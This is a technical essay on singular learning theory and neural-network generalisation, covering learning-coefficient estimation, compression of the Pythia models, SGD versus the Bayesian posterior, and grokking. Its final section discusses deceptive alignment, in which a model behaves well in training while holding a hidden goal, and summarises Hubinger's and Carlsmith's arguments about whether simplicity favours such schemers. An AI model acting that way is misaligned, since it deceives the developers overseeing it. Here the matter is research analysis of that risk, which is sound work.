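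They still disagreed about what to study first. Skalse did not find it very mysterious that overparametrised models can generalise, because an ideal Bayesian would give some prior probability to every computable hypothesis. He wanted to know which functions a network favours. Even a complete answer would explain generalisation only if the functions we meet in practice tend to be simple, which Skalse acknowledged is an assumption about the world.

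*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* raises another objection. Skalse had written that the theory abstracts away from the prior and the parameter-function map, but Foré points out that λ depends on both, as well as on the true distribution. λ also determines a Bayesian learner's expected prediction error. Foré is right about λ, but the theorems treat it as a given number. Someone still has to calculate or measure it for each network and target, and this is the information Skalse says is missing.

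### Total probability and the rate at which it shrinks

P(f) and λ both describe how much of the parameter space a solution occupies. The volume law gives V(ε), the prior probability that the excess loss is below ε when f is the true function. In this law, λ is only the exponent, whereas P(f) measures the total probability, including whatever contributes to the law's constant c.

If the loss for the seven-input networks is the fraction of wrong answers, then for ε below 1/128, V(ε) includes only weights that compute f exactly, so it stays equal to P(f) as ε shrinks. Every function with positive prior probability then has λ = 0, and simple and complex functions differ only in the constant P(f). Watanabe's formula includes that constant in its bounded term, so a theory based only on λ would miss the bias that Mingard and colleagues measured.

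In a model that predicts a continuous quantity, each exact function typically has prior probability zero, as each exact value of the coin's bias does in the coin model. We then have to choose a tolerance before we can compare functions, and λ determines how the comparison changes as more data justify a smaller tolerance.

Suppose V(ε) is ε³ for function A and 10⁻⁶ε² for function B. B has the lower λ, but at a tolerance of 0.001, A has 1,000 times as much prior probability. Their prior probabilities are equal at a tolerance of one in a million. The relevant tolerance is about 1/n, so if A and B fit equally well, the posterior favours A until there are roughly a million observations, and B after that.

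The Oxford experiments therefore provide some of the facts about neural networks that Murfet said were missing, but only at a coarse tolerance and mostly in small networks. To find out whether simple functions also have a lower λ, researchers would need to measure V(ε) in the same network over a wide range of tolerances, using a loss that depends continuously on the weights.

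## Whether the learning coefficient predicts how far a trained network can be compressed

If λ works as a description length in practice, networks with a larger λ should be harder to compress. To test this, researchers have to estimate λ for a trained network and measure how coarsely they can round its weights before its predictions get much worse. Estimating λ is much harder than measuring the rounding, which is easy even for a language model with billions of parameters.

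### Estimating λ near a trained network

We can't find the volume of a large network's low-loss region by drawing weights at random, because almost none of them would fall inside it. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) instead start from the trained weights and explore nearby ones, using a method adapted from Watanabe's WBIC. WBIC flattens the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power β. Under this posterior, the excess loss K averages about λ/(nβ), where n is the number of training examples, so multiplying that average by nβ gives an estimate of λ.

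Write v for the trained weights. Lau and colleagues sample weights w from a density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ|w − v|²)

and estimate the local learning coefficient as

λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(v)).

If the loss hardly rises as the weights move around, the estimate is small.

They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards v, and adds a random displacement. A step takes about as much computation as a training step.

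The power β, called the inverse temperature, determines how much extra loss the sampler accepts. With a smaller β, the sampler explores a larger region with worse predictions. The recommended value in Watanabe's theory is β = 1/log n, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports that other values are more convenient because SGLD behaves better with them. In practice the choice affects the estimates, though it wouldn't if the volume law held exactly at every scale and the sampler were perfect.

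The localisation strength γ determines how strongly the penalty keeps the samples near v. If γ is too small, the sampler can move to a region with lower loss than v, which makes the estimate negative. If γ is too large, the samples reflect the penalty rather than the loss.

We can calculate the effect of γ when the loss is quadratic. In a direction with curvature h, the samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβh + γ), and the loss rises on average by h/2 times this variance. The direction therefore adds

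½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. The true contribution is ½ for any positive h. The estimator gets close to ½ only if h is well above γ/(nβ), and it almost ignores directions with much lower curvature.

### Checks against exact values

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices with no nonlinear step in between. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but it is singular, and a formula Miki Aoyagi published in 2024 gives its exact λ. They generated between 93 and 100 random networks at each of five sizes, from about 1,000 to 10 million parameters, and 54 networks with about 100 million. They report that the estimates were accurate at every size, including when the estimation started from weights found by gradient descent.

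This was a favourable test because the networks themselves had generated the data, with almost no noise, so the model contained the truth. Lau and colleagues also had to tune the sampler separately for each network size. The largest networks needed five times as many steps as the smallest, with each step 25 times smaller. If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the weights diverge, which happened in some runs. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), SGLD also needed tuning to stay numerically stable.

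No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly from a singular model. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that the existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from the minimum. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so for two or more layers the gradient grows faster than these proofs allow. Far from the minimum, a step down the slope can overshoot to a point where the slope is steeper, and the next step overshoots further.

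Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore treat the known values of λ as a benchmark for samplers. They compared five algorithms on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The best was a preconditioned version of SGLD, which adapts the step size for each weight to the size of its recent gradients. In their view, these samplers work near a minimum in practice, but nobody has explained why.

Exact values of λ are not available for ordinary nonlinear networks of this size, so Lau and colleagues advise comparing estimates only between similar networks measured with the same settings. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates the volume itself. Its method needs far fewer samples than SGLD and also works for networks that are not near a minimum.

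### How many bits λ predicts

Urdshals and colleagues, whose two-part code has a redundancy of about λ log n, also give a less formal argument about rounding. Suppose we round each of d weights to a grid with spacing h. The grid divides the parameter space into cells with volume hᵈ. The weights with excess loss below ε fill a volume of about ε^λ, ignoring constants and the multiplicity. If we make the two volumes equal, h = ε^(λ/d). The number of grid values per weight is proportional to 1/h, so each weight needs about

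(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits. In a regular model with ε = 1/n, this is the familiar ½ log₂ n.

But a cell can have the same volume as the low-loss region without fitting inside it. Suppose K = a², where the parameters a and b both lie between 0 and 1 and b has no effect. Then λ = ½ and d = 2. For ε = 1/256, the low-loss region is the strip where a is below 1/16. Its area is 1/16, the same as that of a square with sides of ¼, so the formula gives 2 bits per parameter. But rounding a by as much as ¼ can raise the loss to 1/16, which is 16 times the tolerance. The largest square that fits inside the strip has sides of 1/16, which takes 4 bits per parameter.

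The formula's total of 4 bits is right if we use them all for a and none for b. Ordinary rounding can't do this because it uses the same grid for every weight. If the loss is quadratic in even one direction, a cell that fits must have a width proportional to √ε, whatever λ is. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that they compare volumes instead of checking that the cell fits.

### Compressing the Pythia models

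Pythia is a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order, with checkpoints (saved copies) from many stages of training. Urdshals and colleagues used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because training appeared unstable by then.

To compress a model, they limited every weight to a range from −m to m and rounded it to one of n_q − 1 equally spaced values. They chose m to minimise the loss after rounding. They looked for the critical n_q, the smallest n_q at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5 nats per token. A rise of that size lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 39%. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend sharply near it.

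The critical n_q rose with the estimated learning coefficient λ̂ as training went on. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, straight lines fitted the relation with R² values of about 0.98 or higher. Other tolerances gave similar-looking curves. With m set to the largest weight instead of optimised, the critical n_q still rose with λ̂, but the lines fitted less well.

They also tried other forms of damage:

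| Method | How the tolerated damage changed as λ̂ rose |
|---|---|
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Models mostly had to keep more parameters, but the trend levelled off late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Models mostly tolerated less |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining for 1,000 steps | Not compared, because the loss curves were too irregular |

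Urdshals and colleagues suggest that changes in the size of the weights during training complicated the results for fixed-size noise. The experiments support a rough association between λ̂ and sensitivity to compression, and the association is clearest for rounding.

### Levels or bits

The formula predicts bits per weight, log₂ n_q. Urdshals and colleagues describe the relation as linear in bits in their introduction. In their results and captions, they report n_q itself and call its linear increase "expected" from the formula. If log₂ n_q is linear in λ, however, n_q should grow exponentially with λ.

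The high R² doesn't show which is right if n_q changes by only a small factor. If log₂ n_q were exactly linear in λ and n_q doubled across evenly spaced estimates of λ, a straight line fitted to n_q would still have an R² of 0.99. If n_q quadrupled, R² would be 0.97.

A more serious problem is that the formula predicts far too few bits per weight. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. The estimates of λ for Pythia were in the hundreds. For the largest model, an estimate of 500 implies about 0.00000007 bits per weight. If a later checkpoint needed one more bit per weight, λ would have to rise by 6.9 billion, which is impossible because λ can't exceed d/2 under Watanabe's conditions. The constants that the derivation drops must therefore account for nearly all the bits, and they may differ between checkpoints.

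A stricter test would vary the tolerance ε. If the dropped constants stayed the same, lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.25 should double the number of bits each unit of λ adds. The curves look similar at other tolerances, but that is much weaker evidence.

### What the estimator measured in Pythia

λ is defined in the limit of zero excess loss, and neither side of the Pythia comparison is close to that limit. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks had an average loss 3.3 nats per token higher than the trained network's. In the geometric mean, they assigned the correct token about 1/28 of the probability that the trained network did.

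The Pythia experiments also used a strong penalty, γ = 300, which put the threshold γ/(nβ) at 10. By the earlier formula, a direction with curvature 10 then adds only 0.25 to the estimate, and one with curvature 1 adds less than 0.05. In the larger tests on deep linear networks, where γ was 1 and n was a million, the threshold was about 0.000014. The strong penalty may be one reason why the estimates for models with billions of parameters were only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves consider unrealistic. The sampling runs were also short, at 100 or 200 steps compared with 10,000 to 50,000 for the linear networks, although the Pythia experiments used the more efficient preconditioned sampler.

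If most curvatures are well below 10, the samples are approximately normally distributed around the trained weights, and λ̂ is roughly the sum of the curvatures divided by 20. If the small errors that rounding adds to the weights behave like independent noise and the loss is quadratic, the average rise in loss is also proportional to this sum. So λ̂ and the critical n_q could rise together because both reflect ordinary sensitivity to noise, even if neither measures the exponent λ. This explanation is incomplete because, for a fixed m, it predicts that n_q grows like the square root of λ̂ rather than linearly.

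Training time could also explain the correlation between λ̂ and the critical n_q. In all but the three smallest models, λ̂ rose smoothly throughout training, and plots of the critical n_q against training step look much like the plots against λ̂. Two quantities that both rise steadily will be strongly correlated whether or not one determines the other. The R² values are also weaker evidence than they appear because of how the checkpoints for the fits were chosen.

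Urdshals and colleagues used the same settings for every checkpoint of a given model, hypothesizing that any bias in the estimates would then not distort comparisons over training. But the sampler's step size differed between models, so comparisons between models are less reliable. A more informative experiment would take networks of the same size and loss after the same amount of training, and test whether those with higher λ̂ are harder to round. The Pythia results are encouraging because they suggest that λ̂ reflects a real property of large models, but they don't confirm the formula for bits per weight.

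### Compression bounds that do not use λ

Other researchers use compressibility to explain generalisation without estimating λ. They compress a trained network and use the length of the result to prove an upper limit on its error on new data.

The simplest version starts with a single classifier, fixed before anyone sees the data. If its true error rate is R, the probability that its error rate on n independent training examples is below R − t is at most exp(−2nt²). To cover every network we might end up with, we divide a small allowed failure probability δ among them, and give a network with a code of ℓ bits the share 2^(−ℓ)δ. By Kraft's inequality, the shares add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the code therefore satisfies

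true error ≤ training error + √[(ℓ log 2 + log(1/δ))/(2n)].

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied a more refined bound to networks trained on ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million labelled photographs. "Non-vacuous" means that the bound is better than what we would know without any data. According to the paper, compressing a network with 10% training error and 30% test error to 30 KiB would give a sharp bound. In the simple formula, 30 KiB adds about 27 percentage points to the training error, for a limit of 37% on the test error. The compressed size the paper achieved was about ten times larger. At 300 KiB, the simple formula gives a limit of 94%, which is barely informative.

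PAC-Bayes bounds replace the code length with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a distribution Q over trained networks to a prior P. They usually give an upper limit on the average error of networks drawn from Q. Q can be broad if many nearby weights work equally well, and a broad Q takes fewer bits to specify. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that these bounds are tighter when the prior already favours weights that fit the data.

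Sanae Lotfi, Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues developed this approach with better compression. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports that a 2022 method put an upper bound of 40.9% on the ImageNet error of one network, MobileViT. The first bounds for large language models treated each document as one independent observation. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), there were too few documents for a tight bound, so the models had to be compressed so severely that they wrote poor text. The paper treats tokens as the data points instead, and obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

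Unlike the estimates of λ, these bounds hold for finite n and don't depend on whether a sampler has converged. A poor compression makes the bound loose, but it is still true. However, the bound applies to the compressed network, which may behave differently from the original. The 2025 paper describes the need to compress or quantise as a main drawback of the earlier bounds and presents a method intended to avoid it.

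The two approaches are mathematically compatible. If Q is the prior restricted to weights with excess loss below ε, its divergence from the prior is exactly −log V(ε), or about λ log(1/ε) when ε is small. A low λ would then help give a good PAC-Bayes bound. But the published bounds include the full divergence at the precision the network needs, including constants that λ doesn't capture. At the coarse tolerances used for Pythia, those constants make up most of the divergence.

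A compression bound applies to any network with a short code and low training error, regardless of how researchers found the network. It therefore gives a reason to expect a compressible network to generalise, but it does not explain why training finds one.

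## Whether gradient descent selects what the posterior prefers

To explain why training finds compressible networks, we need to know how it selects among the many networks that fit the data. The theorems about λ describe the posterior, but networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD starts from random weights, then repeatedly estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short step downhill. λ and P(f) can help predict what these networks learn only if SGD tends to end up where the posterior puts most of its probability.

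### Why training could choose differently

The posterior weighs all regions of the parameter space, whereas each step of SGD depends only on the slope at the current weights, so the starting point can determine which solution SGD reaches. In Jin's example of the disappointed worker, the posterior increasingly favours the line of solutions at q = 0 over the isolated solution at q = c = d. But the loss rises in every direction from the isolated solution, so gradient descent that starts close enough to it will converge to it, however much data the worker has.

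Random noise can carry the weights from one solution to another. If we add the right amount of noise to gradient descent, as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) does, the weights should eventually follow the posterior. But this can take far longer than any training run. Suppose every path between two solutions crosses a ridge where the loss is 0.01 nats per observation higher. With 10,000 observations, the ridge is 100 nats high, which multiplies the typical time to cross it by roughly e¹⁰⁰.

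SGD is noisy because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from the posterior if this noise had the right overall level and was equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights.

Real gradient noise varies by direction. In a regular model that contains the truth, the variance of a single example's gradient at the true parameter equals the Fisher information I. With step size η and batches of B examples, SGD's weights fluctuate with a variance of about η/(2B) in every direction. The posterior variance is 1/(nI), which is larger in flatter directions. With n = 1,000, B = 20 and η = 0.04, both variances are 0.001 in a direction where I = 1. Where I = 0.01, the posterior variance rises to 0.1 but SGD's stays at 0.001. If I is zero, every example's gradient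 is zero in that direction, so SGD doesn't move along it, while the posterior spreads out. These flat directions lower λ in a singular model.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size can approximate posterior sampling if we choose its settings well. The analysis describes how the weights fluctuate around one optimum, so it doesn't show whether SGD reaches the optimum the posterior prefers.

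### How often training finds each function

The Oxford group of Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained one network a million times from different random weights and counted how often each function appeared. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. Each run stopped after the first pass through the data with no training errors. They identified a function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

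To estimate the posterior, they used the known result that the outputs of a very wide network with random weights approximately follow a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs on any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. This gives an exact formula for the posterior under squared-error loss, and they sampled a million functions from that posterior.

The average test error was 1.61% for the posterior and 1.88% for SGD. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 99.96% of the posterior sample and 97.70% of the SGD runs. For the most common functions, the two frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten, even though the average function has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. Similar correlations appeared for images of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD. The match was looser with cross-entropy loss, which required a cruder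 approximation of the posterior.

Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by the size of the regions involved. The posterior probability of a function depends on the volume of weights that compute it, while the probability that SGD finds the function depends on the volume of starting weights from which training reaches it. These volumes need not be equal, but if the first varies over hundreds of orders of magnitude, the second will probably vary with it. Mingard and colleagues compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules, which tends to find common shapes first, long before it could explore all the possibilities.

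This experiment tests the posterior's preference, but it measures each function's total probability rather than λ. The agreement is also less surprising than the number of functions suggests. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the error rates on individual images were enough to predict a function's probability. The match across hundreds of functions therefore largely reflects agreement about which of the 100 images are hard, and two accurate classifiers might agree about that even if neither resembled the posterior.

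The two methods' results diverged when 20% of the training labels were randomised. On 50 test images, the average error was 5.8% for the posterior and 13.4% for the trained networks. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior sample but 24.3% of the training runs. This fits the paper's explanation, because noisy labels weaken the posterior's bias, and differences in volume then matter less than other influences on training.

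Training settings also affect which functions the network learns. With Adam, a common variant of SGD, and cross-entropy loss, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size, so it can't explain that difference. In a theoretical limit with infinitely small steps and an infinitely wide network, gradient descent missed functions that accounted for about a third of the SGD runs.

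"Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" concludes that the posterior is the main influence on which functions SGD finds, and that the training method has a smaller effect. This is reasonable for the networks and clean data it tested. But the paper compared SGD with an infinitely wide network, and it mentions that Wenzel and colleagues, who approximated the posterior of finite networks by random sampling, found larger differences from SGD.

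### Pentagons and hexagons

To compare training with the posterior in terms of λ, we need a model small enough that we can work out its solutions. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) used a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. "Superposition" means storing more features than there are dimensions. Only one input at a time is non-zero, with a value between 0 and 1. For an input vector x, the network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b is a vector of six biases.

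Each column of W represents one input as an arrow in the plane. In the important solutions, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the six inputs, and a hexagon represents all six.

| Solution | λ | Loss (mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

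The model has 18 parameters. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so at the hexagon 17 directions matter and λ is 17/2. At the pentagon, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without affecting the loss, so λ is 14/2. In the middle row, the network always outputs the sixth input's average value, 1/12. This lowers the loss by (1/12)² = 0.0069, but the sixth arrow and its bias are no longer free.

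The posterior should therefore prefer the pentagon for small data sets and the hexagon for larger ones. Watanabe's formula for the free energy predicts that the switch happens at about 600 observations. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior for ten data sets at each of a range of sizes and found the switch between 600 and 700. Their experiment tests the posterior's preference directly and supports the theory at realistic sample sizes, although they could not classify the samples reliably below 400 observations.

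They then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 observations. They started one set of runs near a four-sided solution, so that training would pass through several others, and another set of 400 runs from samples of the posterior for 100 observations. The loss had long plateaus, which matched solutions they had already classified, separated by sudden drops. As the loss fell, the estimated λ rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". The estimates for some highly singular solutions were negative, so only the order of the estimates is meaningful.

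Training and the posterior passed through similar solutions but did not make all the same transitions. One common training path went from a four-sided solution to the pentagon, and then to the pentagon with a constant guess. In the experiments, SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although this is the posterior's clearest transition and there was enough training data for the posterior to prefer the hexagon. The paper suggests that a barrier may separate the two, or that the move is very unlikely at any one step. Flatness may be part of the reason. If the sixth arrow is short and its bias is clearly negative, the sixth output is zero for every input and the arrow affects no other output. The loss then has exactly zero slope in these three parameters, so the freedom that lowers the pentagon's λ also leaves SGD with no gradient to follow in them.

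The move to the constant guess is also hard to reconcile with the posterior for the same data. Under their likelihood, with 1,000 observations, the better fit adds about 3.5 nats to the log posterior, while the increase of 1.5 in λ subtracts 10.4. Unless the bounded terms make up the difference of about 7 nats, SGD moved to a less probable solution. The hexagon has the same λ as the constant guess and a lower loss, so the leading terms favour it at every sample size.

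Chen and colleagues propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size. Their analysis supports this for most of the moves they observed and is inconclusive for two. But the hypothesis doesn't require the posterior to favour the move at the sample size used in training, so we can't use it to predict where training will stop.

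### Levine's open problem

Levine borrows the name "Opposing staircases" for an open problem about deep linear networks. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli had solved the training of these networks exactly for certain starting weights. The network learns the independent patterns that link inputs to outputs, starting with the strongest. With two layers, the learned strength a of a pattern with true strength s follows

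τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. If τ is 1 and a starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 is half learned at time 1.3 and one of strength 1 at time 3.5. Between these times the loss hardly changes.

During each pause, the weights are close to a saddle, a point where the slope is zero but some directions still lead downhill. The usual definition of λ fails there, because the region with loss at most ε above the saddle's includes everything downhill, so its volume doesn't shrink to zero as ε does. Levine suggests counting only nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. The problem is to find the right quantity, calculate it at each saddle, and prove or refute that it rises as the loss falls.

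The smallest example counts against his suggested quantity. A network that predicts y as a × b × x, with loss ½(ab − 1)², has a saddle at a = b = 0. Near the saddle, the loss differs from its value there by about ab. The area where |ab| < ε is proportional to ε log(1/ε), so the exponent of ε is 1. At the final solution, ab = 1, the exponent is ½, so it falls rather than rises. In larger networks the exponent can't exceed 1 at any saddle, because the set of parameters with exactly the same loss as the saddle is a surface with only one dimension fewer than the parameter space, and the volume close to such a surface shrinks no faster than ε.

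A proof that used a better quantity would connect the order in which gradient descent learns to λ, the complexity that determines Bayesian prediction error, in a model where we can calculate both. It would not show that training tends to reach solutions with low λ among those that fit equally well. Any learner that adds one pattern at a time becomes more complex as its loss falls, whether or not it behaves like the posterior.

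### Grokking and stages of development

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs badly on new data for a long time, then improves abruptly. The training loss is already close to zero before the improvement, so a better fit to the training data can't explain it. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, propose that the network moves from a memorising solution to a general one, which the posterior prefers because its λ is lower.

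The experiment used networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. Over 100 random starts, the estimate of λ, written λ̂, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved, even though it was calculated from the training data alone. A standard measure of curvature also rose and fell around the transition. The two measures moved in different directions only afterwards, when λ̂ kept falling while the curvature increased. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a fall in λ from a fall in ordinary curvature at the moment of generalisation.

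Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ, but these don't establish that the general solution has the lower value. The formula for the memorising solution gives at most pK/2, where p is the divisor and K is the number of hidden units. The formula for the general solution gives K(3p − 1)/2, which is always larger. In the experiment above, the values are at most 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for generalising. The comparison is unfair because the first formula holds the first layer fixed and so leaves out many directions. Cullen and colleagues also note that the general solution may use fewer distinct units than the network contains, which would lower its λ. Under these formulas, the order would reverse only if it used fewer than 344 of the 1,024 units.

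The amount of data stays fixed during grokking, and so does the posterior. Any movement towards a lower λ must therefore come from training, but Cullen and colleagues say they don't analyse SGD's dynamics directly. Their experiment shows λ̂ changing alongside behaviour, which fits the posterior's preference but doesn't test it.

Work on transformers gives similar evidence. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimated LLC of small language models during training. Cullen and colleagues report that changes in the LLC matched the appearance of new linguistic abilities, and that the LLC curves helped show when certain circuits began to form. This makes the LLC useful for detecting change inside a network, but these results don't show that a low LLC caused one circuit to form rather than another.

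Liam Carroll and colleagues described a related pattern in 2025, in transformers that learn to solve regression problems. Training first produces a general solution and later replaces it with one specialised for the training tasks. The posterior would make the same switch as data accumulate if the general solution had a lower λ and the specialised one a lower loss. But this explanation relies on an analogy, because more training steps are not the same as more independent data.

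### Changing the data to change the choice

A stronger test would deliberately alter λ and see whether training responds. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) attempted this by changing the training data. For each example, they estimated its "susceptibility", or how giving it slightly more weight would change λ̂ for part or all of a network. They then chose the examples that should push the network in the desired direction.

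One experiment used the three-million-parameter transformer design from Hoogland's study. Such models develop induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated phrase by copying what followed it earlier. Induction heads hardly formed when Wang and Murfet removed the influence of the tokens they had identified using susceptibilities, and formed sooner when they multiplied those tokens' weight by two or four. This shows that susceptibilities can identify relevant data, but it is little evidence of what the posterior prefers, since any learner would find repetition harder to learn without examples of it.

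In their other experiment, they trained small transformers to classify whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested, a task from earlier work by Li and colleagues. The training data left out every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore classify all the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the two numbers are equal. Only the counting rule accepts the omitted sequences, so a network's answers on them show which rule it learned.

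When two rules have equal loss, the posterior should prefer the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet created two new data sets by adding sequences that both the nesting rule and the counting rule reject. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra brackets of one kind, and for much of their length more brackets have closed than opened. They trained 100 networks on each data set and scored them on the omitted sequences, from 0 (always follows the counting rule) to 1 (always follows the nesting rule).

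| Training data | Intended change | Measured change in λ̂ | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| With almost nested sequences | Raise λ for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| With almost equal sequences | Raise λ for counting | Fell for both, but much more for nesting | 0.497 |

The almost nested sequences worked as intended, and all 100 networks learned to count. For the almost equal sequences, the prediction about λ was wrong, but the gap between the two rules still moved in favour of nesting, and the networks also shifted towards nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the prediction may have failed because the method was designed for very small changes to the data.

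This is the best evidence so far that differences in λ can predict what SGD selects, because it comes from changing the data and observing the result. But the added sequences also change what the network is directly trained to do. An almost nested sequence looks correct until its last two brackets, and its total count reveals the error, so training on many of them rewards accurate counting. In an almost equal sequence, the counts nearly match but the order is often clearly wrong, which rewards attention to order. An explanation based only on this direct training would predict both shifts without relying on the posterior.

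The original data also produced a mixture of the two rules, and Li and colleagues found that the proportions depend partly on the random starting weights. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ gives posterior odds of 10,000 to 1, apart from a constant factor. Unless the two rules have almost equal values of λ, this mixture suggests that the starting weights have a large influence. Wang and Murfet call the match between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis. To test this hypothesis against the simpler explanation, researchers could look for added examples that give direct practice in one rule but a lower λ to the other, and see which rule the networks learn.

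## What simplicity can say about the goals a network learns

Training data can be consistent with more than one goal, just as Wang and Murfet's bracket data allowed a network to learn either of two rules. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Some AI safety researchers worry about a harder case, called deceptive alignment or scheming, in which a model understands what its developers want but has a different goal, and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. A schemer and an honest model would behave identically in training, so several researchers have tried to use simplicity to predict which one training will produce.

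### The argument that deception is simpler

Evan Hubinger set out the argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He says researchers don't understand the inductive biases of machine learning very well, so he considers two cases. If the outcome depends heavily on the path training takes, simplicity matters little, and he bases his argument on the order in which a model acquires its abilities. If similar training runs all reach much the same solution, he expects it to be roughly the simplest one that fits. He leans slightly towards the second case, partly because of the Oxford group's evidence that training finds a given function about as often as random sampling does.

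Hubinger divides a model into a world model, a procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal, and the goal itself. He assumes training is so demanding that any successful model must understand the world, including what its developers want. The first two parts would then be about the same in every successful model, and only the goal would differ. An honest model could contain the developers' objective written out in full, or a pointer to where it can find that objective, such as a particular person's wishes. A scheming model could have any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, because it would work out that it should behave well for now.

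Far more goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour, so Hubinger expects some schemer to take fewer bits to specify than an honest model. He also compares the simplest goal of each kind. Honest goals take longer to write down as the developers' objective becomes more complex, while a schemer's simplest long-term goal stays the same length. For a complex enough objective, the schemer should therefore be simplest.

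His measure is the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm, regardless of how long the code takes to run. A schemer has to do extra reasoning to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, so a bias towards fast algorithms would make schemers less likely. Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on such a bias. In one translation experiment, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data. He leaves open how large the schemer's advantage is. If it is 10 bits, developers need to shift the odds by a factor of about a thousand, but an advantage of 10,000 bits might require very different training methods.

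### How much a simpler goal saves

Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate this advantage in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He distinguishes the length of a program that reproduces the network's algorithm from the number of parameters the network uses to encode it. He also warns against "trivial simplicity", or calling a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability. Program length depends on the programming language, and he isn't convinced that the constant difference between languages can be ignored here. He prefers to count parameters, because an algorithm that uses fewer of them leaves more parameters for improving the model's performance.

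Carlsmith estimates that a schemer with a very simple goal would need at most about 50 fewer parameters than an honest model. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, or about a million parameters per concept. The schemer doesn't save those million parameters, because it has to understand honesty in order to imitate it. The honest model needs extra parameters only to turn a concept it already has into its goal. If it has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them, which takes 50 parameters at one parameter per bit.

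Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small. Whether 50 bits is small depends on how length affects a model's probability under training. It is one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters, but if every extra bit halves a model's prior probability, 50 bits give odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training follows such a prior. Hubinger's ranking therefore still holds when we measure simplicity by parameter count instead of program length, but we can't say how strongly it favours schemers.

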